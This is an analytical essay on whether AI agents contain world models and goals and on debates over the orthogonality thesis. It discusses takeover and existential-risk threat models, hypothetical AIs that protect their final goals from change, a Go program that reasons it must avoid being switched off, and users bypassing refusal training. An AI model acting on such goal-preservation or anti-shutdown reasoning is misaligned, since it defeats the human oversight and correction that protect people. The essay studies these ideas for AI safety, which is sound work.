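The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time. We ask the agent to pull it ten times and make the door open either at least seven times or at most six, whichever it chooses. A good agent chooses "at least seven". If the options are "at least eight" and "at most seven", it chooses "at most seven". From this switch we can infer that the probability is somewhere near 70 per cent, even if we have never seen the lever.

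For this lever, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect at goals of up to 43 steps, and at most 0.01 if it is perfect at goals of up to 4,201 steps. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the 0.1 guarantee requires goals of up to 85 steps. An agent that can handle long enough goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model, and Richens and colleagues proved that no method could recover one from its choices.

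In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to less general agents. In the theorem, "world model" means only a set of probabilities, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators.

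Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal in every situation would satisfy the theorem without any planning. To learn how an agent chooses, we have to look inside it, as Bush and colleagues did.

The theorem also doesn't show what the agent wants, because the experimenter supplies the goals. A taxi driver who can quickly reach any address must know the city well, but her passengers choose the destinations, so her skill doesn't show where she would go if she could choose.

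### Goals as opposed to competence

Most of this evidence is about competence. Maps, plans and world models help with almost any goal, so finding them in a network doesn't show which goal it has, or whether it has any goal when nobody gives it one. To find that out, we need to know which outcomes stay the same when the network has to use different means.

The Sokoban network gives the best evidence of this kind. After Bush and colleagues altered its plan, it usually still solved the level, by a route it would not otherwise have taken, much as James's frog finds another way round the rim. This counts as directed behaviour unless such behaviour also requires a living body or something at stake. But the experiment doesn't show exactly what the network is directed towards, just as trials that used only cheddar could not show whether the mouse wanted cheddar or any cheese.

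The language models got their goals from the prompt, but the useless key is more revealing because nobody asked the model to collect it. By Dickinson's test for rats, an animal that keeps working for food it no longer wants is acting out of habit. The model always took the key when it needed it, but in only 17 per cent of runs when there was no door. Its behaviour therefore depended mostly on whether the key was useful, and the remaining cases look more like habit than a hidden goal of owning keys.

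A more direct test is to find the part of a network that represents its goal, change only that part, and see whether the network makes a new plan to match. Researchers have done this for a planned route and, in some language models, for a planned rhyme. Arghal and colleagues tried it with the goal square, but they could redirect the model only by overwriting every layer. The evidence that a network contains a separate goal is therefore still much weaker than the evidence that it contains plans.

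## Are intelligence and final goals independent?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the axes of a graph, which are at right angles, so a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. For example, chess programs have become far better players since the 1960s, while nearly all of them have had the same goal. A programmer could also make a strong program play to lose by reversing the scores it gives to positions. If the thesis is right, a superintelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible.

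Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, the skill of predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers think rationality requires more than this. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at scheduling painful operations for Tuesdays, and so be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

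### Possible, easy to build or likely to arise

People who argue about the thesis are often answering different questions. A clock whose hands run anticlockwise is possible and about as easy to make as any other, but few people want one, so nearly all clocks run clockwise. A working clock carved from a single diamond may be possible too, but it would be very hard to make. The same distinctions apply to minds:

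| Question | In the case of paperclips | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it possible? | Could any superintelligence want only paperclips? | One design that would work |
| Is it easy to build? | Would it need much more than planning machinery and a description of paperclips? | How far goals and abilities depend on each other |
| Is it likely to arise? | Will training, competition or human choice produce one? | How people make AI systems, and which systems last |

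Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. He says in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal may not be easy in practice. He also thinks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also reads the thesis cautiously, as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This reading leaves open how likely each goal is. In the same way, a six is not guaranteed with either a fair die or a loaded die that lands on six nine times in ten.

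### Exceptions, and the use of Hume

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid, and can change itself, won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent might need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

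An old objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would find out what is good and then want it. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. For example, believing that a walk would be healthy leads a woman to go out only if she also wants to be healthy. If Hume was right, no discovery by itself could give an agent a new final goal, and the objection fails.

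Bostrom draws support from Hume but does not depend on him. Even if some beliefs do motivate action, an agent might have a contrary desire strong enough to override them, or it might be very intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from a human that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong begins with theoretical agents such as AIXI, which pursues whatever reward it receives, so we can give it any goal whose achievement we can measure. Nobody can run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines asking an agent with similar powers to design the best machine that could exist in our universe for pursuing the same goal. The result would be a highly intelligent physical agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks some goal is incompatible with high intelligence has to say that even this designer would fail, and that a human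 society with a million years and every reason to succeed would fail too.

This makes the denial sound extravagant, but it adds less support than it seems to. If no efficient machine with that goal could exist, no designer, however able, could make one. Armstrong acknowledges that the designers' failures all follow from the one claim that such a machine is impossible, and that they only illustrate how strong that claim is.

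Armstrong next argues that if people can build an AI of roughly human ability at all, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had, if only by copying a brain. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. People will do an even wider range of things as a means to an end. For example, a man with a gun to his head may put all his intelligence into filing papers. Armstrong suggests building the gunman and the threatened worker into one machine. The gunman part would only have to measure how well the work was going and punish failure.

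Such a machine could work towards almost any measurable outcome. It is less clear that the outcome would be its final goal, because the machine might be like a prisoner who works under threat while looking for ways to disarm the guard. Armstrong expects that a worker anything like a human would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages do, but this is a guess about psychology.

In the last step, on superhuman AI, Armstrong mainly argues against convergence, the claim that every superintelligence people could design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers who wanted some other goal would try hard to prevent this, so convergence is true only if all their attempts would fail.

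He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions. Like Scientist AI, it could become part of an agent. If it advised an AI of human ability on how to pursue that AI's goal, the two together would be a superintelligent agent with that goal.

The argument from oracles bears on what is easy to build as well as what is possible, because the oracle is the hard part of the combined system and is the same whatever the goal. The argument assumes that the weaker AI knows which questions to ask and can understand the answers. Armstrong accepts that his arguments are weaker against the more modest claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach.

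### Weak and strong forms

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended. In the weak form, agents of any intelligence can exist with any goal that is feasible to work towards. In the strong form, such an agent also needn't be complicated, inefficient or otherwise odd, and the only extra difficulty in building it, compared with building any intelligent agent, is the difficulty of the goal itself.

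Yudkowsky asks us to suppose that aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat and do useful research. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way. But if the aliens offered to pay us to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, we could not do it, and neither could an agent that wanted this for its own sake.

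We can make the strong form more precise by counting bits. Suppose the machinery for learning and planning takes a billion bits to describe, and a goal such as making paperclips takes 1,000. According to the strong form, describing the whole agent should take about the sum of the two. If the agent also needed 100 million bits of extra design to keep it from abandoning paperclips as pointless, the strong form would be false, although the weak form could still be true.

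Arbital concedes that the number of possible minds is a poor argument for the strong form. If there are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips, then some must also be brilliant and believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and the argument supports both conclusions about equally. But an agent that wants paperclips need not be wrong about anything, whereas an agent with false arithmetic will miscount its supplies, and its plans will fail.

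In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the confidence of the thesis's supporters, some of whom were 99 per cent sure. He thought that perhaps only certain goals could remain stable in a powerful system of realistic size. Only goals about a system's own sensory input might last, because training can't properly check any others, or systems that simply want to spread their influence might have a basic advantage. He also thought most such failures of the thesis would be bad news, since human values seemed to him more likely than paperclips to fail as a goal.

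### A goal and an engine

These arguments treat a mind as a goal plus a separate mechanism for pursuing it. AIXI has a separate channel for reward, Armstrong's oracle gives the same answers to any questioner, and the classical rational agent has a utility function. Armstrong says that if programmers give an AI an explicit utility function to maximise, the thesis is trivially true of that AI, because they could replace the function with any other. He sets this case aside because neural networks, evolved programs and people are not built that way.

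Picturing a mind with a separate goal does little harm when we ask what is possible, because one workable design of that kind is enough, even if every mind that has ever existed works differently. The picture matters much more when we ask what is easy to build or likely to arise. Developers mostly train neural networks, which have no labelled place for a goal, and researchers have found much better evidence of plans in them than of separate goals. Arbital also doesn't claim that every kind of agent can take every goal. AIXItl, for example, can pursue only what it can define in terms of its own input, and nobody could easily redirect it to making diamonds.

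### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

The thesis is best known as a premise in an argument about risk, which Müller and Cannon (2021) set out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could lead to human extinction. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

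They argue that "intelligence" in the premise about control means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while in the premise about goals it means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

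Programs that play Go better than any human have great instrumental intelligence, but they aren't dangerous because they consider only the board. A dangerous Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think this broadly would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. People reflect on their goals and change them. Müller and Cannon conclude that no single kind of intelligence is both wide enough to threaten humanity and too narrow to question its goals, though they accept that badly designed instrumental AI could do great damage.

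Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the program could have all these thoughts and still keep its goal. Considering a claim is different from accepting it. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it will reject the idea because it is intelligent. It can also consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the answer may be no. If it means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the program may agree that killing everyone would be bad and do it anyway, because its goal is to win at Go.

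An agent deciding whether to change its final goal would judge the alternatives by the goal it already has. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would expect people to die as a result. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever option led to more paperclips, which would usually mean keeping its present goal.

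An agent sometimes has reason to change its final goals. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip in its path unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser complies, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. Changing its goal would lead to more paperclips, so the maximiser changes it. Bostrom mentions a milder case, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to trade.

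Häggström's reply shows there is no gap between the two supposed kinds of intelligence, because an agent can think widely enough to be dangerous and still have no reason, by its own standard, to change its goal. He is less convincing on how often such agents would arise. People often revise one goal by weighing it against others, as when a father gives up a promotion to see more of his children. Häggström attributes this flexibility to confusion about what we want. But a trained system's goals may be just as unclear, and then they could shift in much the same way.

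### If there are moral facts

Someone asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that another goal was worthier. He answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, maximising paperclips had never been its final goal. He now admits this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have such a goal and keep it. The agent couldn't do this if three claims were all true: there is an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent must act on that morality once it knows it. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it is true but doesn't rule it out.

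Unlike most objections, this one would limit what is possible. Moral realists sometimes support it by arguing that a superintelligence would learn ethics just as it would learn calculus. But errors in calculus can cause an agent's bridges to collapse, whereas an agent with the wrong ethics need not fail at anything it is trying to do. Reasoning may not correct its ethics either. Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, has consistent preferences and no false beliefs about pain, so if his indifference is a mistake, he can't discover that just by making his views more coherent.

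Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not be safe. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom in which the correct morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this morality might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

Armstrong suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström. A superintelligence that revises its goals as it develops might end up with one of several goals, depending on where it started. Designers would then have some choice of goals, but less than the orthogonality thesis implies.

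### Values that move with thought

Jessica Taylor defends an intermediate view of this kind, which she calls the obliqueness thesis. In her view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but does not bring all agents to the same ones. She argues mainly against the strong form of orthogonality. She also argues that minds don't divide as neatly as the usual picture assumes, with beliefs that converge on the truth as an agent becomes more intelligent and values that stay the same.

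One of her arguments is that an agent with little computing power can't work out consistent preferences about everything, so its preferences will contain contradictions. A more capable agent tends to remove these contradictions, partly because others could exploit them. The form of an agent's goals therefore depends on its intelligence.

This is a fair point against the strong form, since a highly intelligent agent with very inconsistent preferences would be hard to build. But consistency doesn't determine what the preferences are about, so an agent can be as consistent about paperclips as about human welfare. Thornley's reply to coherence arguments also applies here. An agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid exploitation.

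Taylor's argument from logical induction concerns statements that a market's axioms neither prove nor refute. The price of such a statement eventually settles, but proof doesn't determine where, so two markets may settle on different prices. In this respect the price is like a value. But it also changes as traders notice connections between statements. Suppose one statement trades at 60 cents and another at 30, and someone then proves that the first implies the second. The first can't be more probable than the second, so at least one price has to move. Taylor suggests that an agent's judgements about what is worth having may also change this way as it thinks, with no guarantee that all agents will eventually agree.

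A designer might answer that the market could supply only the beliefs, with a fixed utility function kept outside it. Taylor thinks that simple attempts at this separation tend to fail, because a powerful search for good predictors may find a program with aims of its own. This doesn't show that every such design must fail. The analogy fits people better, since their values are part of their reasoning. For example, people who study risk sometimes decide that their own dislike of small bets makes no sense.

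Taylor's argument about ontology, an agent's account of what exists, applies to a wider range of minds. Suppose a woman wants to survive, which she takes to mean keeping the same body. She then learns that her body replaces many of its atoms over the years, and wonders whether an exact copy of her would be her. Her original goal doesn't settle the question. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that first thought of paperclips as bent wire would have to decide which arrangements of fundamental particles count as paperclips. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating goals into a new ontology.

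Some translations are easy, though. People who learn that tables are mostly empty space still recognise tables. When a translation is hard, the agent has to make a choice that its old goal left open, so learning does affect what it pursues. But it might still pursue something very like paperclips. The argument therefore suggests that an agent whose goal never changes is harder to build than it might seem, but it is only weak evidence that an agent couldn't have paperclips as its goal.

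Taylor also appeals to the trade-off between beliefs and utilities. Different pairs of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choices, and beliefs change with intelligence, so she doubts that values can be wholly independent of intelligence. But the trade-off concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, and the agent could still have separate parts for its beliefs and its goals. Taylor guesses that values come close to converging as intelligence grows, though she says the question is hard even to state in numbers. Her view doesn't imply that they would converge on values that are good for people.

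### Does selection favour intelligence as a goal?

Some writers influenced by the philosopher Nick Land think that values change in a particular direction, towards valuing intelligence itself. In a version of the argument from April 2026, they accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible but argue that when systems compete and improve themselves, selection favours goals that promote intelligence. They argue that a paperclip maximiser has to keep redefining "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changes, while a rival that wants intelligence for its own sake does not. They also cite human history, in which drives that evolved for winning status or exploring the next valley have led people to build rockets and particle colliders.

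Critics replied that this attacks a claim nobody holds. They read the thesis as a claim about which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and they consider it obvious that competition makes some goals more common than others. They are right about what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, but some readers take the thesis as a forecast. In a small informal poll of people interested in AI risk, 14 out of 16 said it implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the pollster changed the wording, 10 out of 13 chose answers about what is possible.

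Whether selection would matter in practice depends on how heavy the burden is and how long the competition lasts. A paperclip maximiser can see that intelligence is useful and seek it as a means, so at first it may do almost as well as its rival. Suppose they start with equal resources, and the rival's grow by 10 per cent a year while the maximiser's grow by 9.9 per cent. The rival has less than 10 per cent more after a century, and about 2.5 times as much after a thousand years. If the maximiser took control of everything before then, its goal could survive.

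Land's followers reply that even a ruler without rivals must keep solving hard problems, or its rule will decay. But a paperclip maximiser already has that reason to stay intelligent, since its rule protects its paperclips.

### Values that evolved with intelligence

In living things, intelligence and values developed together. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces values back to autopoiesis, as Weber and Varela did with purposes. An animal that spits out a bitter berry may avoid being poisoned. Its sense of taste rejects a harmful choice that natural selection would otherwise have eliminated by killing the animal. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling such mechanisms "vicarious selectors". They include pain, hunger and fear and, in humans, learned ideas and social norms.

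These mechanisms predict and evaluate at the same time. A bitter taste is unpleasant and also signals that the food may make the animal ill. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence and goals even though they always occur together in nature.

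He also thinks that the frame problem would defeat an agent with one fixed goal and no other values. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give about 4 × 10^88 sequences. But chess programs consider only some of these. They concentrate on promising moves and evaluate positions by features that tend to lead to victory. These evaluations are values of a sort, but they serve the goal of winning, and a program that played to lose would need different ones. An intelligent system may therefore need many subordinate standards, but they don't have to be human standards or restrict its final goal.

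Heylighen's main example of a designed system is the language model. He says that language models have no inherent values, because they don't have to keep themselves in existence, and that they get their goals from users. But they learn from human writing, which contains people's values as well as their knowledge, so he thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them either. If we ask a model to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", its answer will almost certainly be that this is wrong. Heylighen says that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human bodies as raw material.

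This is a good reason to expect language models to follow common norms most of the time, so it bears on which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely. But a model can know what people approve of without aiming at it. Human writing includes crime novels and propaganda, and a model that has learned from them can write a convincing speech for a villain. Heylighen himself explains that developers have to train models to refuse requests such as how to make a bomb, and that users can sometimes bypass this training. If models always learned good values along with knowledge from human writing, they wouldn't need the extra training.

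How well the biological argument applies to a designed system depends on how people build it. Natural selection shaped animals' senses, learning and motives together, toward the same outcome, over a very long time. Developers can train a model to predict text and then reward it for something else. The model's knowledge and values may still become entangled, which would make its goal harder to change than the strong form of the thesis implies. Even then, someone could attach a simple program with a strange goal to a system that answers questions well.
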